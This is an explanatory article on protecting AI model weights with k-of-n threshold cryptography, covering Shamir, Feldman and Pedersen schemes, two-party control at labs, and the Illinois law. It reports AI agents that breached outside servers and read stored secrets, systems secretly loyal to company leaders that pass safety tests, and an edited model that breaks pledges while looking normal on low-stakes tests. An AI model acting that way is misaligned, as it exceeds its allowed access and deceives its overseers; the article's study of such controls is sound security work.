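# Threshold cryptography for controlling changes to AI model weights

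## Why a developer would give up sole control of its model's weights

Threshold cryptography divides a secret power, such as the power to decrypt a file or sign a document, among several parties, so that at least a set number of them must act together to use it. Cryptocurrency custodians already guard funds this way. The same technique could protect an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that largely determine how it responds. The developer would encrypt the weights and divide the key among n key holders (people, organisations or devices), any k of whom could together decrypt the model, train it further or put it back into service. This arrangement is a k-of-n gate, and because cryptography enforces it, no manager can waive it. Its parts are ordinary commercial products, but complete gates around the most capable ("frontier") models are mostly still proposals.

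Model weights are expensive to produce. RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A company that has spent that much has an obvious reason to protect the weights from theft. Its reason for letting outsiders veto its own use of them is much less obvious and has to do with promises.

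### Promises that a developer can undo

Suppose that an AI agent runs a sealed tender for a hospital. A building firm will submit its real lowest price only if the agent keeps the figure from rival bidders, and the agent agrees. The agent may be entirely reliable; perhaps no rival could ever talk it into revealing the price. But the company that built it can retrain it tomorrow, or run a different model under the same name, and the new version may pass the price to anyone the company favours. Such an act, in which a developer changes, replaces or stops its own agent against what the agent had promised, is an override. Whatever the agent told the firm, the firm is relying on the developer's restraint. (The developer might also read the bid straight out of the agent's stored files. Stopping that takes protected hardware, a processor mode that shields code and data from the machine's owner.)

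*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, defines a commitment as an actor binding itself so that going back would be impossible or leave it worse off. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. In an example similar to the tender, an AI system could earn trust by binding itself to erase private information, which people cannot reliably do. The tender agent does not meet this standard because someone other than the party that made the promise can break it, and the agent loses nothing from the breach once retraining has changed what it will do.

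*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) discusses an AI that can rewrite its own goals. Others would trust such an AI less to give up a quick gain to protect its reputation, because after cheating one partner it could rewrite itself into an AI that keeps its word and start building trust again. A developer with sole control of the weights can change its agent in the same way.

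A very small edit can change a model's priorities. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) describes experiments on a test model that had learned to weigh promises against benefits, assigning strengths of about 12 to an ordinary promise and 24 to a formal pledge. After two of its weights were edited, the model scored 83.3 percent on cases where a large benefit was supposed to override a formal pledge. It still kept both kinds of promise when the benefit was small. As far as anyone knows, frontier models have no such convenient pair of weights, but the pattern is troubling for a developer because a client who tested the edited agent on low-stakes cases would notice nothing.

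A better-behaved agent would not settle the matter either. In the philosophy of promising, the power to release a promise belongs to the person who received it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether six language models respect this. They scripted workplace chats in which an assistant promises one employee to do something and somebody later calls it off. When a colleague with no say in the matter cancelled directly, and the operator's instructions were silent on who may cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 percent of runs and OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol in 83 percent. Part of that is plain forgetting, since the two models also dropped 31 and 17 percent of the promises that nobody had cancelled. One paragraph of policy in the instructions repaired most of the fault in both. So an agent can respect the rule about whose word counts, and the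 building firm would want one that does. That respect is a product of the agent's weights and instructions, though, and the developer controls both. (A different failure, the subject of *Empty Commitments* (2026), is the promise that an agent could never have kept, for example because it has no memory from one session to the next. The tender agent has the means to keep its word.)

The firm could ask for a contract instead. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) explain that non-disclosure agreements often disappoint because the injured party has to notice the leak, gather evidence, go to court and prove harm, and nobody can monitor every use of a piece of information. In their economic model, a seller who expects the buyer to take an idea without paying discloses nothing, so there is no deal. They propose letting AI agents for the two sides bargain inside protected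 hardware that deletes everything if they fail to agree. They also propose splitting the secret k-of-n across hardware from different providers, so that breaking into one machine reveals nothing. This is probably the neater solution for a negotiation that ends the same day, because the agents' programs only have to stay fixed for that session. An agent that serves clients for years needs repairs and upgrades, and every upgrade is an opportunity for an override. Game theorists have also studied agents that publish their code so that partners can check in advance what they will do, but this has the same weakness, since, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out, someone can modify the code after the inspection.

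*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which attach a penalty to breaking one's word, from "hard" ones, which remove the option, as when an army burns its boats. A penalty clause in the firm's contract would be soft. A k-of-n gate is hard for the developer acting alone, but the developer can still change the agent if enough key holders agree. Some means of reversal is necessary. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", as a warning about commitments that nobody can call off. The system was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership could not act. The drawback of the gate is that an urgent repair to a misbehaving agent also has to wait for the key holders.

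An AI system may also distrust its developer. Forethought's research note *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) lists reasons why it might doubt the developer's offers: people routinely lie to models in tests, the developer selects everything a model sees, and no law forbids defrauding an AI system.

### What there is to lock

RAND uses "weights" for all the parameters that a model learns in training, which take up terabytes in frontier models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can isolate weights as one digital object on guarded servers, while research know-how is spread across code, chats and people's heads. Controlling access to weights is therefore plausible.

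Anyone who can read and replace the weights can copy and change the model, so three actions need controls: decrypting, fine-tuning and redeploying. Decrypting turns the locked file back into usable numbers, and any copy made at that moment is permanently outside the scheme's control. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples, which a developer could use to teach the tender agent to leak. Redeploying means putting a particular version to work under the agent's name. It needs a separate check because the company could override the agent without any training by swapping in an older or more compliant model it already has.

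### Four threats

An outside thief wants a copy of the weights. RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model and perhaps a second, citing press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Abusing stolen weights costs much less than training them. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

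A rogue insider already has access to the developer's buildings and computer systems. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced, in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, that an OpenAI engineer had been charged with using a hidden device to intercept conversations in an executive conference room. This is an allegation, and it does not involve stolen weights. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, quotes the company as having no indication that the engineer improperly accessed them. If the account is true, it illustrates how close an ordinary employee can get to confidential information. The usual defence is to require a second person's approval, which some laboratories already do.

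An AI agent with staff credentials can do whatever the credentials permit, and it may go wrong because an attacker has hijacked it or because of its own training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also breached OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets there. If the whole key to a model's weights had been one of those secrets, encrypting the weights would not have protected them. *Governable Individuals* (2026), a proposal for agents whose weights change piece by piece as they learn, offers a sensible first defence against an agent that enlarges its own powers. Any change that widened such an agent's authority would have to be signed with the operator's key and entered in a public log. This restrains the agent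 but not the operator, who holds the key.

The developer itself can also be the threat, with its management, engineers and security staff acting together. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* examines an extreme version, in which the heads of an AI project build systems that are secretly loyal to them and that pass the relevant safety tests. An override of the tender agent is the same act at a smaller scale. A company that keeps all the shares of a divided key in, say, five of its own offices is much better protected against thieves, insiders and hijacked agents, but not against itself, since an executive can order all five offices to comply.

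This is the only case in which the developer restricts itself, and it is by far the hardest. The developer owns or rents the machines, employs the people who run them, and had the unencrypted weights when training ended. If it kept a copy of them, it can use that copy to bypass the threshold controls.

### The cryptographic tools

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can restore it. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and is fast enough for very large files. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

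The owner of a private key can use it to create a digital signature on a document, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed and whether the document has changed since. In practice, the signer first computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the document, and signs that. Altering a single weight in a model produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two files with the same hash, so signing the hash is as good as signing the file.

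A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it on request without ever releasing it, so a thief who copies the disks does not get the key. But anyone with the authority to command the module can use the key, so a module under the developer's sole command gives the building firm no protection from the developer.

### Two keys and a 3-of-5 gate

A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A key for AES-256, a standard symmetric encryption method, is 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Dividing the key is far more practical than dividing the file, because under the usual method each share is as large as the secret. Five shares of the weights would take up 10 terabytes, while five shares of the key would take up 160 bytes.

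Cloud companies already use two layers of keys, as Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* explains. A data key encrypts the data, and a second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key. The software vendor WorkOS describes a routine that applies directly to weights. A machine generates a fresh random data key, encrypts the 2 terabytes of weights with it, has the data key wrapped, stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted file, and erases the unwrapped one. To read the file, the machine requests that the data key be unwrapped, then uses it to decrypt the file. The encryption also produces an authentication tag, a check value that reveals any tampering with the encrypted file.

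With the second layer, replacing the wrapping key takes little computation. AWS's *About data encryption* notes that customers can re-encrypt just the data keys and leave the bulk of the data alone, so only 32 bytes have to be redone. They can also combine symmetric encryption for the data with public-key encryption for the data key. This combination suits a gate well because the developer can lock each new version of the model with the public half of the wrapping key, without asking anyone. Opening it requires the private half, so that is the half to divide.

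*CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes an encrypted format for model files that leaves a file useless to anyone who copies it without the key, and protects its readable header with a digital signature. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a more radical design that divides the weights themselves. Each participant trains and runs one part of the model, and regular random transformations make parts from different times incompatible, so that a full copy never exists in one place. That design suits groups who train a model together from the start. A developer that already has its weights in one file can lock them more simply by dividing the wrapping key.

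The tender agent's gate could be 3-of-5, meaning that the private wrapping key is split into five shares and any three can open the weights. The developer holds two shares, and an auditing firm, a university laboratory and a trustee for the agent's clients hold one each. A thief has to steal three shares, and the key remains usable if any two are lost. The developer needs at least one outsider for every decryption. Of the ten possible combinations of three shares, only one excludes the developer. The three outsiders could use it to open the weights without the developer if they ever obtained the encrypted file.

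## Two-person approval in AI laboratories today

AI companies enforce two-person approval with access-control software, which sets the files each account can use and blocks access to the weights until a second person consents. The company's own systems hold the whole key, rather than dividing it, and use it whenever the software permits.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose that the tender agent misreads prices in foreign currencies, and an engineer needs to fine-tune it. On an ordinary day her account cannot open the weights. A well-run system would handle her request roughly like this:

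1. She asks the software for access to one particular set of weights and touches a physical security key plugged into her laptop. A thief who has only her password cannot do this.
2. She writes down why she needs access.
3. An authorised colleague reads the reason, perhaps calls her about it, and approves or refuses. The software rejects an approval from her own account.
4. The software gives her account a temporary permission, say for eight hours. When she starts the fine-tuning job, the storage system checks the permission and decrypts the file.
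5. The software logs the request, the reason, the approver and the time, so that security staff can compare them with what her account did next.
6. After eight hours the permission lapses, and nobody has to remember to withdraw it.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a working two-person approval system, which the company calls two-party control. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and obtain a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic expects the system to make an attacker who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights, and to leave security staff with less access to monitor.

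Expiry does not recover a copy that has already left, so Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary, and the speeds here are illustrative. At one gigabit per second, a 2-terabyte model would leave in about four and a half hours, well within the engineer's eight hours. At ten megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days, and someone would probably notice. Limiting outgoing data does not prevent an override, such as teaching the tender agent to leak bids, because no weights have to leave the data centre.

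### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic discussed two-party control in a July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*. In October 2024 it published a non-binding plan to use multi-party authorisation to end standing, high-privilege access to weights. By May 2025 two-party authorisation was in operation, as one of more than 100 controls introduced with the release of Claude Opus 4. In the release announcement, Anthropic described two-party authorisation as an established practice at other security-conscious organisations, and a limit on outgoing data as more unusual.

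The 2025 report also covers changes to code. In code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, some changes need additional reviews, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically. Anthropic uses Claude to supplement its review of routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. Limiting Claude to a supplementary role is sensible, because an AI system that could give the second approval could approve changes written by another copy of itself without proper scrutiny. Outside companies that run Anthropic's models must have equivalent protections, including approval controls for deploying a model.

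These controls had to meet AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. ASL-3 leaves out the insiders who matter most here. It covers "basic" insider risk, from people who have neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insider risk, from people who have standing access or can request temporary access, and it also excludes insiders working for a state. The standard therefore offers no assurance against the engineer in the example, and probably none against her approving colleague. Two-party control surely makes theft harder for both of them, since each would need an accomplice or a careless colleague, but Anthropic did not claim that this was enough. Anthropic introduced the broader exclusion that same month by amending a footnote. Before then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated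 state-compromised insiders".

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. The policy summarises the security side as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and allows the specifics to change. It sets a much more ambitious goal for a later stage, when AI could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer then be able to argue convincingly that even insiders with the most access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Making that case would probably require restrictions on everyone, including the chief executive.

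That recommendation accounts for the possibility that a company's own leaders are the threat. However, it is addressed to the industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it if competitors don't. It calls for internal restrictions, such as compartments and monitoring, with no outside key holder.

Two items in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, are more relevant to the tender agent's problem. The company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027. AI systems would search these records for worrying behaviour by staff and by other AI systems. The company has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Such a check could reveal that someone had quietly swapped the tender agent for an older model, if the building firm had some reason to trust the result.

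Other companies are hard to compare from their published documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not determine whether the company had kept them. The researchers also caution that a laboratory may do more or less than it publishes.

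### Security levels and the SL5 draft

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights ranks protection by the attacker it would probably stop. Level 1 is for amateurs, level 3 for criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 for the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 for those agencies' top priorities. A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at about level 3. That estimate is rough and perhaps generous, given how many insiders Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover. The same article recounts a reported breach in April 2026, in which access given to a contractor let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The case illustrates that a company's security depends partly on its suppliers, although using a model is not the same as having its weights.

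Level 5 now has a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), designed for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A non-profit task force published version 0.1 in March and wants laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former CISO of Google DeepMind. Being listed does not imply endorsement, and the draft is not binding on these companies.

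One of its controls, AC-3(2), is a two-person rule whose number and basic text come from a catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards institute. Under this rule, which NIST calls dual authorization, two authorised people must approve a sensitive action before the system carries it out. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the approvers to make collusion less likely, and to think about emergencies in which waiting for a second person could endanger the public.

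Thiergart and colleagues apply the rule especially to operations on the most capable models and on the keys that protect them. For any operation on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian with the highest of five levels of clearance. The employer interviews custodians and their references, screens them again every 13 months and monitors their work intensively. The weights themselves sit in isolated enclaves that run only tested and signed code, so someone with an approved request cannot improvise once inside. (Current AI chips still fall short of the draft's hardware requirements.)

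The draft permits enforcing the rule through either an authorisation workflow in software, such as the one that handled the engineer's request, or cryptographic split knowledge, in which each person holds only part of what is needed to unlock the weights. An attacker who rewrites the workflow software can defeat the first method, but split knowledge would still require both people's parts. The difference may be small for a company worried about a single bad employee. It matters much more against an attacker with $1 billion, who would presumably target the workflow's administrator, and even more for a developer that wants to bind itself.

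Anthropic's published account of two-party control is consistent with an approval workflow. Neither it nor the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap mentions a divided key. This is weak evidence about what the company does, because Anthropic leaves details that could help attackers out of the public Roadmap. A laboratory that did use threshold cryptography for its weights might keep quiet about it for the same reason.

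### The Illinois law

Protecting weights is also becoming a legal matter. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to require annual independent compliance audits.

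The act counts both unauthorised access to a model's weights and unauthorised modification of them as a "critical safety incident", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the signing, gives the deadline for reporting an incident as 72 hours, or 24 if it poses an imminent threat to life or safety. Developers have until January 2028 to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure their models. While the bill was pending, an amendment in the Illinois General Assembly required this framework to address modification or transfer of unreleased weights by "internal or external parties", so the drafters evidently had employees in mind as well as hackers.

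They probably did not have the company itself in mind. If management approves a change to its own model, the change can hardly be unauthorised. The Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal rules, is even narrower on tampering. It would count a modification of weights as a critical safety incident only if the modification was unauthorised, deliberate and malicious (Anthropic, 2026). Under either definition, a developer that retrained the tender agent to leak bids would probably have no tampering incident to report, though it might well be breaking other laws.

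### Who can change the rule

A two-person rule in software is a setting that an administrator can change. The administrator could add an approver who will cooperate, reduce the number of approvals from two to one, or create an emergency account that needs none. It might be even easier to bypass the approval software and change the storage system's permissions directly. Some gaps exist without bad intent. In 2025 Anthropic said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

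Companies can require review of changes to the code that enforces two-person approval, as Anthropic does for some changes to its security infrastructure, so that one administrator can't weaken the rule without a colleague's consent. But the review requirement is also a setting, and however many layers of review a company adds, its own employees control the last one.

An executive can override two-person approval without changing the rules. Suppose one wants the agent to pass the building firm's price to a favoured rival and orders the retraining. The engineer files a request, truthfully stating that management ordered the change. Her colleague approves it on the same grounds, and the permission expires on schedule. Every entry in the log is correct, but the building firm never sees the log. Either employee might refuse, resign or warn the client, a restraint that a company run by one person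 would not have. The executive can then ask somebody else. A yearly audit could find the entry, quite possibly months after the tender closed.

Written policy is harder to change than a software setting, but the same people control both. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the *Responsible Scaling Policy* propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so clients can learn that a promise has changed, but they have no vote on the change.

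The developer could appoint an outsider as the second approver, such as the university laboratory that holds a share in the 3-of-5 gate. If only software enforces the rule, an administrator can end the laboratory's veto by deleting its account. The veto can survive this only if nobody can decrypt the weights without something the laboratory holds.

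## Dividing a key so that no single person holds it

The crudest way to give the laboratory something indispensable is to cut the wrapping key into five pieces and hand it one. Each piece of a 256-bit key would be about 51 bits long. The holders would need all five pieces, so losing one would lock the weights permanently. Each stolen piece would also make the key easier to guess. A thief with four pieces would have only about 51 bits left to guess, few enough to try every combination.

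*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows why padlocks are impractical for dividing control, using a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's two-page paper replaces the locks with a mathematical scheme that is still the usual way to divide a key. The paper's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally, and the cryptographers who later repaired the scheme's weaknesses had certificate authorities and databases in mind. The scheme works for any key, but using it for a frontier model's wrapping key is still a proposal.

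### Hiding a key on a curve

To divide a key so that any k holders can rebuild it, a dealer writes down a polynomial of degree at most k − 1. The constant term is the key, and the dealer picks the other k − 1 coefficients at random. The curve's height at x = 0 is therefore the key. Holder 1 receives the height at x = 1, holder 2 the height at x = 2, and so on. Just as two points determine a straight line, k points determine this curve, so any k holders can work out its height at zero. With only k − 1 points, that height could still be anything.

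The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by that prime is kept. The prime must be larger than both the key and the number of holders. For a 256-bit key, it would be slightly above 2²⁵⁶. With 97 as the prime, the key can be any number from 0 to 96, and the arithmetic can be done by hand.

Suppose that the tender agent's wrapping key is 42. A 3-of-5 gate needs two random coefficients, and the dealer draws 15 and 7:

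f(x) = 42 + 15x + 7x² (modulo 97)

| Holder | x | 42 + 15x + 7x² | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| Auditing firm | 2 | 100 | 3 |
| Developer | 3 | 150 | 53 |
| University laboratory | 4 | 214 | 20 |
| Clients' trustee | 5 | 292 | 1 |

The developer has two points on the curve and everyone else has one. Shamir suggested this kind of weighting for companies, with three points for the president, two for each vice-president and one for each other executive.

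Now the developer and the trustee want to rebuild the key from shares 1, 3 and 5. They don't have to find the whole curve. For any parabola, the height at zero is a weighted sum of the heights at 1, 3 and 5, and the weights (called Lagrange coefficients) depend only on which holders take part:

- Holder 1: (3 × 5) / ((3 − 1) × (5 − 1)) = 15/8, which is 14 modulo 97.
- Holder 3: (1 × 5) / ((1 − 3) × (5 − 3)) = −5/4, which is 23.
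- Holder 5: (1 × 3) / ((1 − 5) × (3 − 5)) = 3/8, which is 61.

Dividing by 8 modulo 97 means multiplying by 85, because 8 × 85 = 680, which is one more than a multiple of 97. So 15/8 becomes 15 × 85 = 1,275, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 97. The weighted sum of the shares is 14 × 64 + 23 × 53 + 61 × 1 = 2,176, which leaves a remainder of 42.

### What two shares reveal

Without the trustee, the developer can compute only 14 × 64 + 23 × 53, which leaves 78, so it knows that the key is 78 plus 61 times the trustee's share. If that share is 1, the key is 42. If it is 36, the key is 43, and if it is 83, the key is 0. As the unknown share runs from 0 to 96, the key takes every value from 0 to 96 exactly once.

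These values are all equally likely, so the developer learns nothing about the key from its two shares. For each candidate key, exactly one pair of random coefficients would have produced the developer's shares of 64 and 53, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any of the 9,409 pairs.

This only works because of the remainders. In ordinary arithmetic, the developer's shares would have been 64 and 150, and the developer could work out from them that the key equals 21 plus three times the last coefficient. That would rule out every key that is not a multiple of 3.

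The same formula shows why a share can't be smaller than the secret. If the trustee's share could take only 50 values, the developer could narrow the 97 possible keys to 50. The gate therefore divides the key rather than the weights, because each share of the weights would have to be at least as large as the weights themselves.

An attacker with unlimited computing power would do no better than the developer, because the two shares do not contain the answer. Most cryptography is weaker because it assumes that some calculation is too hard to carry out, and that assumption can be wrong. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different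 mathematics, are unaffected.

No such discovery can break Shamir's scheme, but it could break other parts of the gate. Anyone who could compute the private half of the wrapping key from the public half would not need any shares. The shares also normally reach their holders in encrypted messages, which an eavesdropper could record.

### Catching a dishonest dealer

The dealer has been honest so far, but suppose it sends the trustee 50 instead of 1. The trustee cannot tell, because any number from 0 to 96 is a plausible share. Holders 1, 2 and 3 would still recover 42, but holders 1, 3 and 5 would get 24, and the weights would stay locked.

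A developer acting as dealer could keep the key and send all three outsiders random numbers instead of valid shares. The outsiders might discover this only in an emergency, when they tried to open the weights without the developer. The dealer's signature on each share would prove who sent it, but not that it was correct.

Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, solved this by having the dealer publish every coefficient in a disguised form that the holders can calculate with but cannot read. In the best-known version, the disguise is to raise a fixed number g to the power of the coefficient, modulo a second prime p. Take p = 389 and g = 16. The powers of 16 modulo 389 repeat every 97 steps, so the exponents follow the same modulo-97 arithmetic as the shares. The dealer publishes three numbers, all modulo 389:

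- 16⁴² = 25, for the key
- 16¹⁵ = 278, for the second coefficient
- 16⁷ = 171, for the third

The laboratory, at x = 4, has received the share 20. It computes 16²⁰, which is 365. Then it computes 25 × 278⁴ × 171¹⁶ from the published numbers, and that is 365 too. The two agree because multiplying powers adds their exponents. The second calculation amounts to raising 16 to the power 42 + 15 × 4 + 7 × 16 = 214, and 214 leaves 20 when divided by 97. Had the dealer sent 21, the first calculation would have given 5, and the laboratory would have known at once. In general, holder i checks that

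g^f(i) = C₀ × C₁^i × C₂^(i²) × … (modulo p)

where C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on are the published numbers, one for each coefficient.

In this scheme, the holders don't have to send messages to the dealer or to each other. Feldman imagined using it to share a secret among an entire nation.

When the holders rebuild the key, they can also use the published numbers to test each share before using it. Without this check, a dishonest trustee could submit 50 in place of 1. The others would then compute 24 as the key, while the trustee, who knows the real share and has now seen theirs, could compute the correct key, 42.

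Finding the exponent 15 from the number 278 is called the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone can solve it in this example by trying all 97 exponents. With primes of many hundreds of digits, no publicly known method can solve it on today's computers, though a large enough quantum computer would. Feldman's check therefore weakens the secrecy that Shamir's scheme offered, because the key stays hidden only as long as this problem is hard to solve.

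*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) restores absolute secrecy by adding a random mask to each coefficient. The dealer publishes g^a × h^b, where a is the coefficient, b is the mask, and h is a second number chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals it. For every candidate key, exactly one mask fits the published number, so the number doesn't rule out any key. The masks are the coefficients of a second polynomial, and each holder receives one point on each polynomial. The holder's check is much the same as before, but the shares are twice as large.

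Pedersen's scheme has the opposite weakness to Feldman's, because a dealer who could compute which power of g equals h could hand out bad shares that pass the check. Pedersen also proves that every scheme in which only the dealer sends messages has at least one of these weaknesses. If even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not fool the check, any number that passed the trustee's check would lead to the right key. Given enough time, the developer could then try numbers until one passed, combine it with its own two shares, and open the weights without the trustee.

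Pedersen's weakness is probably preferable for a secret that must be kept for many years. The dealer can exploit it only by solving the underlying mathematical problem before sending the last share, whereas a thief can save Feldman's published numbers and wait for a better method. This advantage may not apply to the tender agent's gate, however. If the wrapping key is based on discrete logarithms, its public half is g raised to the private key, which is C₀, so the thief would have that number even under Pedersen's scheme.

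### A key that nobody has ever known

A dealer who passes every check still knows the key. If the developer deals, it can write down 42 and ignore the gate. If the auditing firm deals, everyone has to trust the auditing firm. Distributed key generation avoids the problem by making every holder a dealer. Pedersen describes it in four steps:

1. Each holder picks a random number, its contribution to the key.
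2. It divides the contribution with a random polynomial of its own and sends one piece to each holder, including itself. It signs the pieces and publishes the numbers needed to check them.
3. Each holder checks the pieces it has received. If one fails, the holder publishes it with the sender's signature, which proves who cheated.
4. Each holder adds up its pieces. The total is its share of the final key, and the final key is the total of all the contributions.

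This works because the sum of five parabolas is another parabola, whose height at zero is the sum of their heights at zero. Here is one possible run for the 3-of-5 gate, modulo 97:

| Dealer | Contribution | Piece for 1 | Piece for 2 | Piece for 3 | Piece for 4 | Piece for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 10 | 60 | 73 | 49 | 85 | 84 |
| Holder 2 | 55 | 41 | 90 | 8 | 86 | 33 |
| Holder 3 | 71 | 50 | 53 | 80 | 34 | 12 |
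| Holder 4 | 28 | 66 | 0 | 24 | 41 | 51 |
| Holder 5 | 72 | 41 | 78 | 86 | 65 | 15 |
| **Total** | **42** | **64** | **3** | **53** | **20** | **1** |

The totals are the same shares as before, but this time nobody knows that the key is 42. The developer, as holders 1 and 3, knows the contributions 10 and 71 but only two pieces of each of the others, one too few to reconstruct them. Every key is equally likely as long as one holder draws its contribution at random and fewer than three of the others collude.

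If the holders use Feldman's check, each publishes g raised to the power of their contribution. Multiplying the five published numbers gives 25, the public half of the wrapping key, so the developer can start encrypting immediately. The private half exists only as shares unless three holders rebuild it, and with threshold decryption they can decrypt without rebuilding it.

### Cheating on the outcome

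In Pedersen's four steps, a holder who finds a bad piece exposes the cheat and stops, so one dishonest holder can halt the process. Practical versions drop the cheat's contribution and continue, which lets a cheat choose between two outcomes.

Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, showed that a few dishonest participants could bias the keys from another of Pedersen's protocols, which is widely used and relies on Feldman's check. Suppose the developer wants an even public key. As holder 3, it sends the laboratory a bad piece, and the laboratory complains. By now all five holders have published g raised to their contributions, so the developer can calculate that the public key will be 25 with holder 3's contribution and 6 without it. The developer therefore ignores the complaint and lets the others disqualify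 holder 3. If the key had been even with the contribution, the developer would have supplied the correct piece. With two chances instead of one, it gets an even key about three times in four.

To prevent this, the holders settle complaints before anyone can tell what the key will be. They first share their contributions under Pedersen's masks, which reveal nothing, and decide whom to disqualify. They publish the unmasked numbers only after that. A holder who misbehaves at this stage can no longer withdraw its contribution, because the others have enough pieces to rebuild it and include it anyway. This method requires some extra communication.

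The bias looks like a minor danger for a gate around model weights. The developer in the example could drop either, both or neither of its contributions, so it could choose among four public keys, but it would not know the matching private key for any of them. The flaw matters more in cryptographers' security proofs, which often assume a perfectly random key. Even so, Gennaro and colleagues found that the simpler protocol is good enough for some uses, including one common kind of threshold signature. Later protocols are stronger and need few rounds of messages. *Adaptively Secure, Universally Composable Distributed Generation of Discrete-Logarithm Based Keys*, a paper from IBM Research, presents one that always finishes in three rounds if most participants are honest, even against an attacker who chooses which participants to corrupt while the protocol is running.

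The assumption that most participants are honest recurs throughout this literature. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* explains that with an honest majority, a protocol can guarantee that corrupt recipients won't stop an honest dealer from sharing a secret. A 3-of-5 gate already depends on an honest majority, because three corrupt holders could open the weights. In a 4-of-5 gate, three corrupt holders could not open the weights, but they might be able to sabotage the protocols that create and maintain the shares. The paper offers a version of Feldman's scheme that remains secure even when most participants are corrupt.

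### Renewing shares before they leak

A tender agent might serve clients for five years, which would give a patient thief five years to collect shares of the key. The thief might copy the developer's two shares from two offices in the first year and the trustee's share in the fourth. No single break-in would look disastrous, but the three copied shares together would unlock the weights.

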